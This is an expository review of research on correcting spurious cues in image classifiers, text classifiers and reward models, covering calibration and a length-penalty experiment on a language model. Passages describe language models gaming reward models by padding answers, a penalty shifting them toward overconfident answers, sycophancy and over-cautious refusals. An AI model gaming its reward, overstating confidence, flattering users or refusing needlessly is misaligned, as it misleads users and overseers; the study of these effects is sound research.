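ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains an unintended spurious cue. Many training images in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters. Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across all tested models was 10.7 points.

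They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at the watermark, the texture or the background. In the table, the watermark gap is the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W. The carton gain is the increase in accuracy on carton images when they carry the watermark. The background gap is the drop in accuracy when each object appears on a background from a random class instead of its own.

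| Training | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
| Watermark augmentation | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 |
| Texture augmentation | 25.9 | 36 | 5.7 |
| Background augmentation | 25.0 | 36 | 4.7 |

Targeting the watermark worked well and increased the background gap by only 3%. Texture augmentation increased the watermark gap by 2% and the background gap by 9%. The 20% rises in the carton gain amount to 6 points, which is only three images because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. These increases are far smaller than the ones in UrbanCars. Freezing the rest of the network may have limited how far its reliance could move.

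EIIL had a bigger effect, raising the watermark gap to 33.5 while lowering ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 71.6%. Li and colleagues also report larger differences between networks with different pretraining. For example, one version of SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, had a background gap of 10.4, compared with 5.4 for a standard network of the same design. But SWAG's developers were not correcting for a particular cue, so this difference does not show that a correction moved reliance to another cue.

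The ImageNet-W results include probabilities as well as accuracy, while the UrbanCars results include only accuracy. Adding the watermark raised a standard ResNet-50's average probability of "carton" by 7.6 percentage points across all images and by 42.5 points on images of cartons. For a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, the increases were 4.9 and 50.1 points. The texture-trained network therefore responded more strongly to the watermark than the standard one on cartons, but less strongly across all images, nearly all of which show something else. This does not support the claim that correcting for texture makes a network overconfident in the watermark.

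Khani and Liang tested a smaller network on CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs. The task was to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings and hair colour as spurious cues. One version received the photograph and both cues, and the other received the photograph and earrings only. Each had 1,000 labelled training examples, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs. (The labels in their results table say "necklace", but their text says earrings, and the figures for the one-cue version match those of their earlier earrings model.)

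Removing hair colour lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.9% to 83.5%. Reliance on earrings was measured by setting the earrings input to whichever value gave the worse prediction for each photograph. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy under this test from 68.5% to 66.7%, so the gap between ordinary and test accuracy grew from 15.4 points to 16.8. Accuracy on people who wore earrings without lipstick, already the hardest group, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

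This test is closer to an attack than the UrbanCars tests are, because it uses the worst value of a cue for each input and holds the rest fixed. But the effect is small, and the experiment removed hair colour only as a separate input. Hair was still visible in the photographs given to the network.

### Corrections that cover both cues

When a correction covers every strong spurious cue, a model has fewer other cues to rely on. With labels for both cues in UrbanCars, all four label-based methods reduced the background, object and joint gaps. Domain-independent training did best, with gaps of 2.2 points for the background and 1.0 for the object, and no drop in accuracy when both were misleading. Last-layer retraining was much less effective and left a joint gap of 45.2 points.

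These corrections lowered in-distribution accuracy from 97.6% to between 89.0% and 91.6% for three of the methods, and to 71.1% for subsampling, which discards images until all four combinations of the cues are equally common. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images, so subsampling leaves about 1% of the data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, make the same general criticism of methods that need group labels, that each additional cue divides the data into smaller groups.

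Li and colleagues designed the last-layer ensemble to work without the labels or the discarding. A developer names the types of cue and supplies an augmentation that alters each. For UrbanCars, this means swapping backgrounds and objects between the two classes of car. The ensemble has a shared feature extractor and several output layers, each trained on one type of augmented image or on the originals. Another classifier estimates which type of alteration a new image resembles, and the ensemble weights the output layers' predictions by that estimate.

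On UrbanCars, the ensemble had a background gap of 2.1 points, an object gap of 2.7 and a joint gap of 5.9, with an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, it reduced the watermark gap to 6.2, the background gap to 3.8, and both measures of reliance on texture. Averaging the output layers instead of weighting them with the classifier gave a watermark gap of 17.8. The ensemble shows that displacement between known cues is avoidable, but it does not address displacement to a cue that the developer has not thought of.

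### Later studies, including medical images

Later results are mixed. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, ran tests on the UrbanCars dataset using frozen features from CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions. A simple uncorrected classifier was right 38.7% of the time on its worst combination of class and cues. PRISM, which uses a language model to guess the spurious cues and then removes the matching directions from the features, lowered this to 3.2%. When PRISM was given the names of both cues, it reached 17.7%, still below the uncorrected classifier.

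Mertia and colleagues interpret this as displacement. They found that the feature directions for background and object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, and argue that removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. But PRISM made performance worse for both cues and lowered overall accuracy from 81.2% to 61.5%. A simpler explanation, which they also suggest, is that PRISM damaged the features that describe the car. Their own method, which doesn't require naming the cues, separates images of different classes that the features place unusually close together. It reached 81.2% accuracy on the worst combination.

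*MiMu* (2025) indirectly supports the idea that reliance moves to another cue. A model trained on photographs with both a background cue and a watermark cue relied less on the background than a model trained with the background cue alone. This is expected if a model divides its reliance among the available cues, but the experiment compared training sets and did not correct a model's reliance on either cue.

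In a test on speech, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent pattern. The test used CREMA-D, a set of recordings in which actors express six emotions. The researchers trained a separate group DRO model for each of five ways of grouping the speakers by sex, race or age, and tested every model on all five groupings. Compared with the standard model, training with speakers grouped by sex lowered worst-group accuracy for sex from 62.0% to 59.4% and slightly raised it for race. Training with four age bands raised worst-group accuracy for those bands from 52.6% to 57.9%, but lowered it for groups combining sex and race from 59.5% to 51.6%. These results are weak evidence on whether reliance moves to another cue, because the researchers ran each model only once, without tuning, and the standard model may not have used these attributes as cues at all.

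In medical imaging, there is good evidence that corrections work on the cue they target, but little evidence about other cues. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training data so that the diagnosis matched the patient's sex in 95% of cases, then reversed this relationship in one test set. They measured AUROC, the same kind of score as the AUC for the coloured digits, where 50% is chance. Rebalancing the data raised AUROC from 46% to 84% on the reversed set. On retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the cue, the best method raised it from 74% to 98%. Each dataset had only one designated spurious cue, so the experiments could not detect whether reliance moved to another.

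*RoentMod* (2025) covers chest X-ray models with several shortcuts. Training on both real and edited X-rays reduced the models' use of shortcuts and improved detection of every condition tested, including on X-rays from two outside datasets. This improvement makes a large, harmful shift to another cue less likely, but the models could still have come to rely more on an uncorrected cue if it remained useful in the test data. Testing for this would require changing such a cue separately, as UrbanCars does with the object. Detecting overconfidence would also require recording probabilities, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the images.

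## The confidence of classifiers corrected for a spurious cue

In the few studies on the subject, correcting a classifier for a spurious cue usually lowered its confidence. This may be only weak evidence against the displacement argument, because average confidence can fall while confidence rises on the inputs an adversary would choose. Whether that happens depends partly on the training objective.

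### What three training objectives do to the log-odds

The earlier example of overlapping cues shows the difference. Cues a and b are each right 95% of the time and share half their errors, so an uncorrected logistic model gives each a weight of 1.81. They conflict on 5% of inputs, and each is right on half of those. Suppose a developer wants to correct for a, has unlimited data, and trains each model until its loss is as low as possible.

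Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a chosen weight. If examples labelled +1 have weight v₊ at some input and examples labelled −1 have weight v₋, the log loss is lowest when

log-odds of +1 = true log-odds + ln(v₊ / v₋)

To balance a, the developer weights examples where a is wrong 19 times as heavily as the rest. When a is +1, this lowers the log-odds of +1 by ln 19, or 2.94. The model's weight on a falls from 1.81 to −1.14, while its weight on b stays at 1.81. Because the weight on a is now negative, the model is more confident in b's answer when a disagrees with it. This added confidence is justified on the reweighted data, where b is right in 95% of conflicts, but not on the original data, where b is right in only half of them.

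In a product of experts, the developer first trains a cue-only model, which can use only the unwanted cue, and then trains the main model in combination with it. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, describe the combination as adding the two models' log-probabilities and rescaling. With two classes, this adds their log-odds. The combined model has to fit the labels, so the main model learns what the cue-only model leaves unexplained:

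main model's log-odds = true log-odds − cue-only model's log-odds

The cue-only model's weight on a is 2.94, so the main model's weights are 1.81 − 2.94 = −1.14 on a and 1.81 on b, the same as reweighting produces. The training signal is also similar to that of reweighting. If the main model starts at 50%, the combined model's error is 0.05 on examples the cue-only model gets right and 0.95 on those it gets wrong, a ratio of 1 to 19. Utama and colleagues point out that the main model therefore learns little from the easy examples, which in effect shrinks the training set. A smaller training set can itself cause overconfidence.

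Confidence regularisation is Utama and colleagues' own method. They train an ordinary model, the teacher, and then train a second copy to reproduce the teacher's probabilities after softening them. If the teacher gives class j probability pⱼ, and the cue-only model gives the correct label probability β, the new target is

target for class j = pⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−β)

With two classes, this multiplies the teacher's log-odds by 1 − β, like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each training example. When the cue-only model is 95% confident in the correct label, a teacher probability of 97.4% becomes a target of 54.5%. When the cue-only model gives the correct label almost no probability, the target stays close to the teacher's probability.

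The table compares the models, including one that is never given *a*. The last two columns show what happens if *b* later becomes random while *a* stays reliable.

| Training | Confidence when cues agree | Confidence in b's answer when cues conflict | Average confidence if b is random | Share right if b is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.4% | 50% | 73.7% | 72.5% |
| Deleting a | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
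| Reweighting or product of experts | 66.1% | 95% | 80.5% | 50% |
| Confidence regularisation | 55.6% | 50% | 52.8% | 72.5% |

On inputs like the training data, reweighting lowers average confidence from 95% to 67.5%, although the model is still right 95% of the time. If an adversary reverses b on an input where the cues agreed, the reweighted model gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence, while the uncorrected model's confidence would have been 50%. If b becomes random, the reweighted model is overconfident by about 30 percentage points and the uncorrected model by about 1. A developer who looked only at average confidence on inputs like the training data would conclude that reweighting had made the model underconfident.

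Confidence regularisation avoids this, but it doesn't change any of the model's answers in this example. If it improves accuracy on shifted data, the improvement must come from something the example leaves out, such as how a network learns new features.

### Accuracy and calibration in text classifiers

Utama and colleagues tested these methods on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 that they fine-tuned for classification. Each shifted test set made a known cue misleading:

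- HANS tests models trained on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. It contains pairs that share most of their words, whether or not the second sentence follows from the first.
- The symmetric version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, makes the wording of a claim useless for predicting whether the evidence supports it.
- PAWS tests models that judge whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Its questions share nearly all their words, but most pairs are not duplicates.

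The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6 | 61.1 | 85.8 | 57.9 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 61.7 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 60.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularisation kept accuracy on the original MNLI and FEVER data, while the product of experts reduced it. Part of the gain on HANS did not come from correcting for the cue, since training a second copy of the model on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities alone raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%.

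Calibration also improved, but Utama and colleagues calculated expected calibration error only on MNLI's ordinary development sets. On one of them, it was 9.0 points for the standard model, 7.7 for the product of experts and 5.4 for confidence regularisation. It rose to 9.9 for learned-mixin, a product of experts that learns how much to use the cue-only model on each input. For HANS, they plotted confidence on one subset, where the regularised model was less confident and its more confident answers were more likely to be right.

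A model choosing between two classes is always at least 50% confident in its answer, so the PAWS accuracies set a minimum for overconfidence. The regularised model was right on 19.8% of the non-duplicates, so it was overconfident on them by at least 30 points. The standard model was overconfident by at least 40 points. Confidence regularisation also lowered accuracy on duplicates among ordinary Quora questions, from 88.4% to 85.0%. Utama and colleagues attribute this drop to the training data, because the cue-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora examples, compared with 12% for MNLI. Most of the softened targets were therefore close to 50%, which left the model little to learn from.

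Other methods also train directly for lower confidence. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) moves part of the target probability from the correct label to a dummy class on examples where a teacher is over 90% confident. Compared with the original model, accuracy on the symmetric FEVER set rose from 55.1% to 60.3%, and the corrected model was less confident on its mistakes. But the targets for the real classes keep the same proportions, so rescaling the outputs without the dummy class could undo much of the drop in confidence. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) adds a penalty on overconfidence to the training loss. With methods like these, lower confidence mostly shows that the training worked as intended, and is little evidence of how losing a cue affects a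 model's confidence.

### Lower confidence in DBR

*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence because its loss does not directly penalize confidence. They fine-tuned BERT-base and used its gradients to find the three words in each training example that most affected its output. In a second round of training, they masked these words at random, more often in examples where a simple model could confidently predict the label from those words alone. They then penalized the difference between the outputs for the masked and original text.

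The corrected model's confidence shifted towards lower values, most clearly on FEVER and PAWS. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS and from 33.5% to 41.8% on PAWS, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5%. Because confidence fell and accuracy rose on PAWS, the model became less overconfident there. Its average confidence still exceeded its accuracy by at least 8 points, since confidence in a two-class prediction can't be below 50%.

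The penalty discourages any answer that depends on three words, whether or not they are spurious. The model may therefore have spread its reliance over more of the sentence. In one example, the uncorrected model depended heavily on the name "sweeney" and gave a wrong answer at 39% confidence. After the correction, more words contributed, and the model gave the right answer at 68%. So confidence can rise on individual inputs even when the overall curve shifts down. Li, Tang and colleagues describe the curves but do not give averages or separate right answers from wrong ones.

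### Group DRO in the 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods on images. One dataset, Squares, consists of artificial images of a small red square on a plain background. The network must decide whether the square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the spurious cue. In the symmetric version, the background matched the class in 98% of the images. The training set had only 800 images, including eight for each of the two combinations in which the background did not match the class. In the asymmetric version, the background was informative for only one of the classes.

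The researchers trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and then applied each correction to it. The table gives accuracy in percent on test sets with equal numbers of all four combinations. P-ClArC, one of the other methods, removes the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the background.

| Training | Symmetric: average | Symmetric: worst group | Asymmetric: average | Asymmetric: worst group |
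|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.1 | 1.8 | 68.1 | 12.0 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 50.3 | 77.1 | 58.8 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 63.0 |

Because two brightness values determine almost everything in a Squares image, Delzer and Bender could plot the network's confidence for every combination of them. Group DRO lowered confidence on both versions of Squares, and on the symmetric version it also lowered accuracy on the common combinations. P-ClArC improved accuracy on the unusual combinations without lowering confidence or accuracy on the common ones. Correcting for a cue therefore does not always lower confidence.

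Part of the fall under group DRO may come from weight decay rather than the group weights. Delzer and Bender generally used a weight decay of 0.1, which they note might seem unusually large, to stop the network from memorising the rare images. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay can improve calibration even in networks not corrected for a spurious cue. Running the same training with equal group weights would separate the two effects.

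Memorisation also limits how far the log-odds formula for reweighting applies to large networks. If a network already fits every training image with near certainty, reweighting has little loss left to multiply. Delzer and Bender give this as a likely reason why retraining the last layer on balanced data had almost no effect on symmetric Squares. The network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly before retraining, and its confidence plot was virtually unchanged afterwards.

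The study examined one spurious cue at a time, and Squares has no obvious second cue that a network could rely on instead. Two of the real datasets appeared to contain additional, accidental cues. In one sample of cancer images, a black bar appeared only on slides of healthy tissue, and in the celebrity photographs, background colour seemed to correlate with hair colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these cues, so they could not test whether correcting for the intended cue had increased reliance on them.

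### Low calibration error alongside shortcut use

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned five language models, including BERT, on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that most influenced it were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, 92% to 97% of predictions relied on shortcuts by this definition, and every model had a calibration error of only 0.01.

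Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results vary too much to establish this. On a hate-speech task, 92% to 95% of predictions relied on shortcuts even though calibration was poor, with an error between 0.36 and 0.48. Some of the two-class figures are also hard to believe. DeBERTa's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on film reviews was about 0.95, so its calibration error of 0.47 would require nearly all its correct answers to have confidence close to 50%. Their definition of a shortcut also includes words such as "awesome" in a positive review, which many people would consider a core cue. Still, the AG News result shows that a model can have a low calibration error while relying heavily on a few words.

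This is possible because calibration describes an average over a particular mix of inputs. At each level of confidence q,

share right at q = Σ over groups g of (share of inputs at q in group g) × (accuracy on group g at q)

The background-only classifier for UrbanCars is perfectly calibrated at 95% confidence in training because it misclassifies only the 5% of images with a misleading background. An adversary who can change the background can move every input into that group. More test images from the training distribution would measure the same average more precisely but would not reveal the problem.

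Temperature scaling on held-out training data has the same limitation. It fits the temperature to the usual mix of inputs, so a classifier already calibrated on that mix keeps its 95% confidence.

### Calibration across several domains

Testing calibration separately in several domains is more informative, if the cue's reliability differs between them. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, call a classifier f calibrated on multiple domains if, for every confidence level q and every training domain e,

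P(label is 1 | f(x) = q, domain e) = q

They prove a theorem for linear classifiers with a logistic output, on data whose features are normally distributed given the label. The relationship between the spurious features and the label varies across domains. If there are enough domains and they differ in sufficiently varied ways, any such classifier that is calibrated in all of them gives every spurious feature zero weight. The number of domains required grows with the number of spurious features.

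Suppose a core cue matches the label 80% of the time everywhere, while a spurious cue matches it 90% of the time in one hospital and 60% in another, independently of the core cue given the label. When the cues agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1 (97.3%) in the first hospital and 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 (85.7%) in the second. A classifier that uses both cues gives these cases the same confidence in both hospitals, so it cannot be calibrated in both. A classifier that uses only the core cue is calibrated in both if its confidence is always 80%.

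Calibration across domains does not guarantee a useful classifier. If the labels are balanced in every domain, a classifier that always outputs 50% is also calibrated in all of them.

The requirement that domains vary enough is especially important for the displacement argument. Suppose a developer collects car pictures from several cities. The background's reliability varies between cities, but the object matches the car 95% of the time in all of them. A corrected classifier that relies on the object could be calibrated in every city and still fail when an adversary changes the object. The test detects reliance only on cues whose reliability varies in the data, and a developer who doesn't know about a cue is unlikely to have varied it on purpose.

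### Confidence when the other cue breaks

Testing claim 2, that confidence in the replacement cue becomes too high, requires an experiment in which the corrected cue stays reliable and another cue fails. None of the experiments in this section provides that test. In HANS, symmetric FEVER and PAWS, the misleading cue is the one the correction was meant to address, and Squares has only one designated spurious cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues did make the other cue fail in their UrbanCars experiments, but they reported accuracy, not confidence. Their ImageNet-W results come closest because they include the probability of "carton" after training on altered textures, but those results were mixed.

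The UrbanCars accuracies allow a rough estimate of overconfidence for one method. On images where only the background was misleading, the standard network was right about 82% of the time. Its confidence cannot exceed 100%, so it was overconfident by at most 18 points. The network corrected for the object by subsampling was right about 33% of the time on such images. Its confidence was at least 50%, so it was overconfident by at least 17 points. The correction therefore increased overconfidence on these images, unless the standard network's confidence was close to 100% and the corrected network's was close to 50% on nearly all of them.

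This is evidence for claim 2, but only for one method and one cue. Subsampling also discarded about 90% of the training images, which could have increased overconfidence by itself. A network trained on an equally small random sample would show how much of the increase came from the lost data.

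## A length penalty that made a language model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues recorded confidence in their length-penalty experiment, where the corrected language model became less accurate and more confident. The UrbanCars experiments did not include confidence measurements.

### Why reward training favours long answers

To build a reward model, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt and train the model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The training objective also includes a term that keeps the language model close to its original version. If training finds the best balance between the two, the new probability of each answer is

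new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β lets the reward change the model more.

People choose longer answers somewhat more often because longer answers are sometimes more useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always preferring the longer answer would match about 57% of human choices in two preference datasets. A reward model can learn this weak cue and apply it to answers that are long for no good reason. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used a reward model to score 4,000 answers and found that the scores rose strongly with length. A language model trained on such scores can earn a higher reward by padding its answers.

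### The experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about 3 billion parameters. Their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they left unchanged throughout. They subtracted a penalty from its score:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens in the answer / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models with different random seeds at each setting, for 600 steps. At λ = 8, an answer 25 tokens shorter gains 2 points.

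They then tested the models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and asked them for the probability that each answer was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the answers were correct. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
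|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The fall in AUROC means that stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

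The control models, trained the same way but without the penalty (λ = 0), stayed close to the original model in accuracy and confidence. The penalty therefore caused the change at λ = 8, where accuracy, confidence, calibration error and AUROC all showed statistically significant differences from the control. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, accuracy and confidence each changed in the same direction as at λ = 8, but the changes were within or near the range of chance.

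Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, was 24 percentage points in the control and 43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of the increase and higher confidence for the other 4. A model whose stated confidence is about 80% almost regardless of the question would become more overconfident after any training that made its factual answers less accurate. To find out whether length penalties are special in this respect, researchers would need to compare the penalised model with one that had lost as much accuracy for another reason.

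(The calibration error at λ = 8 does not quite fit the other figures. It cannot be smaller than the gap between confidence and accuracy on the same answers, yet it is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43. The figures may cover slightly different sets of answers, for instance if some outputs contained no readable probability.)

### Whether the penalty moved reliance to confidence

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for their result, in which a correction removes the reward for one spurious cue and the model then learns to exploit another. They propose that the length penalty discouraged hedging because hedging adds words, and that the reward model already gave confident answers higher scores.

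*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for the second part. It tested five reward models, including the one in this experiment, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

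The proposed mechanism remains untested in the trained models. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether reward depended more on the confidence stated in those models' answers, but they suggest a regression that could check this. They also did not measure whether the penalty made refusals more common.

It is also unclear how much length bias there was to remove. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit on training answers left little room for more. At λ = 8, answers became 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. The researchers set λ by hand rather than matching it to the reward model's reliance on length, so the penalty may have replaced a mild preference for long answers with a strong preference for short ones. The correction would still have had a harmful side effect, but a smaller penalty might have avoided much of it.

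Other evidence suggests that a length penalty does not always cause overconfidence. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models, using a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, but the penalised models gave over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues described these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred in models trained without the penalty. If the pattern is real, a length penalty can also make a model too cautious.

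Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, was another plausible replacement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than other answers, so a reward for brevity might encourage endorsement. But in the penalty experiment, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when a user questioned them did not change significantly. It was 58% at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. This was a different measure of sycophancy, so it does not rule out an increase in endorsement.

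The questioning came closer to adversarial input than any other part of the tests, but no attacker searched for prompts that would make the penalised model fail. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a correction can increase overconfidence, but does not show whether it makes a model easier to attack. It used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and measured only stated confidence.

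### How other cues can change while their weights stay the same

A linear reward model shows how a penalty on length could affect confidence and accuracy together. Lamparth and colleagues measure reliance by fitting such a model to the rewards for a set of test answers:

reward = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

The weights g come from least squares, so the remainder is uncorrelated with the cues. Their standard correction, a projection, subtracts the length term:

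corrected reward = reward − g₁ × length

If the developer fits the corrected reward on the same answers, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The correction will therefore always appear to have worked on those answers.

Training, however, acts on whole answers, whose cues tend to vary together. When the cues in the original model's answers follow a normal distribution, Lamparth and colleagues show that reward training shifts their averages by

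change in averages = Σ × g / β

where Σ contains the variances and correlations of the cues. In an invented example, the reward gives a weight of 1 each to length, stated confidence and accuracy, and β is 1. Every cue has an original average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because hedging makes answers longer, and 0.3 with accuracy, because longer answers contain more relevant facts. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

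| Cue | Weight before correction | Weight after | Average before correction | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The reward for length had encouraged longer answers, which contained more hedging and more correct facts. Removing it raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers accuracy by 0.3, even though the reward's weights on both stay the same. Alavi describes a similar loss in classifiers, where one cue had accidentally been offsetting another. A penalty large enough to make the weight on length negative would raise confidence and lower accuracy further.

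The example shows that the language model can produce more of a spurious cue after a correction even if the reward model's weight on that cue does not increase, but it does not establish that this happened in the experiment.

### Why test answers cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original reward. They ask whether true quality improved and whether the average of any other spurious cue changed. They prove that test answers alone are not always enough to distinguish four of the possible outcomes.

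Their proof uses four original models and one reward model. The test answers, the reward model's scores, the correction and even the true quality of every test answer are identical in all four cases. Only the correlations in the original models' own answers differ. With β set to 1, removing the reward for length has these effects:

| Outcome | Correlation of length with the other spurious cue | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the other cue | Change in quality |
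|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

(The proof allows a range of small positive correlations between length and quality for bias substitution, and 0.1 is one of them.)

A benchmark calculated only from the test answers can't distinguish these cases, because the answers are the same in each. Lamparth and colleagues call a correction a silent non-op when neither quality nor the other cue changes. They also describe corrections whose outcome depends on which test answers the developer used to design them.

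The paper's definition of bias substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts a change in another cue in either direction. In the proof's example, the other cue becomes less common. If that cue's correlation with length were −0.5 instead of 0.5, it would become more common and the proof would still hold, so the result also covers the kind of replacement that the displacement argument predicts.

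The theorem rules out a guarantee, but test answers can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which reward models' accuracy on a benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the performance of models trained or selected with them. The theorem also requires the test answers to differ from what the original model would write. If a developer tests on the original model's answers and knows β, they can estimate what the trained model will do by reweighting those answers by exp(reward / β). This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the original model rarely gives.

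The more direct solution is to examine answers from models trained on the original and corrected rewards. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this identifies the outcome if the developer can measure true quality and every relevant spurious cue. In practice no list of cues is complete, so a good result shows only that no measured cue took over.

### A published correction that passed its own test

The problem appears in real reward models corrected with an earlier method by Huang and colleagues. The method fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length across all prompts, then subtracts the curve from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts together fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

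They then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. This choice depends only on how answers to the same prompt differ, while the curve also reflects differences between prompts, such as harder questions getting longer answers. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it rose from 0.076 to 0.096. With one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen GSM8K answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

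The harm was otherwise small. Average GSM8K accuracy across the five reward models fell by less than one percentage point, and on AlpacaEval the correction helped with two reward models and hurt with two. A different correction, by Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones and removes it. This reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the chosen answers for four.

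Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish that a correction had succeeded without changing another spurious cue. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' new tests. Another twelve reported better answers from the trained or selected model but did not measure the full set of other cues. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true quality. Many of these corrections may still have worked well. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the corrected models' answers.

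### Length corrections that overshoot

A correction can also reverse the bias it was meant to remove. Fein and colleagues tested this with GSM8K problems, where a correct answer can be long or short. For each problem, they generated a correct answer (171 words on average) and a wrong answer of similar length (184 words). They then asked a language model to make the correct answer wordier, which raised its average length to 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is the original or the wordier version.

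An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa language model, chose the correct answer more often when that answer was wordy. Several newer reward models chose it less often when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to reduce the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

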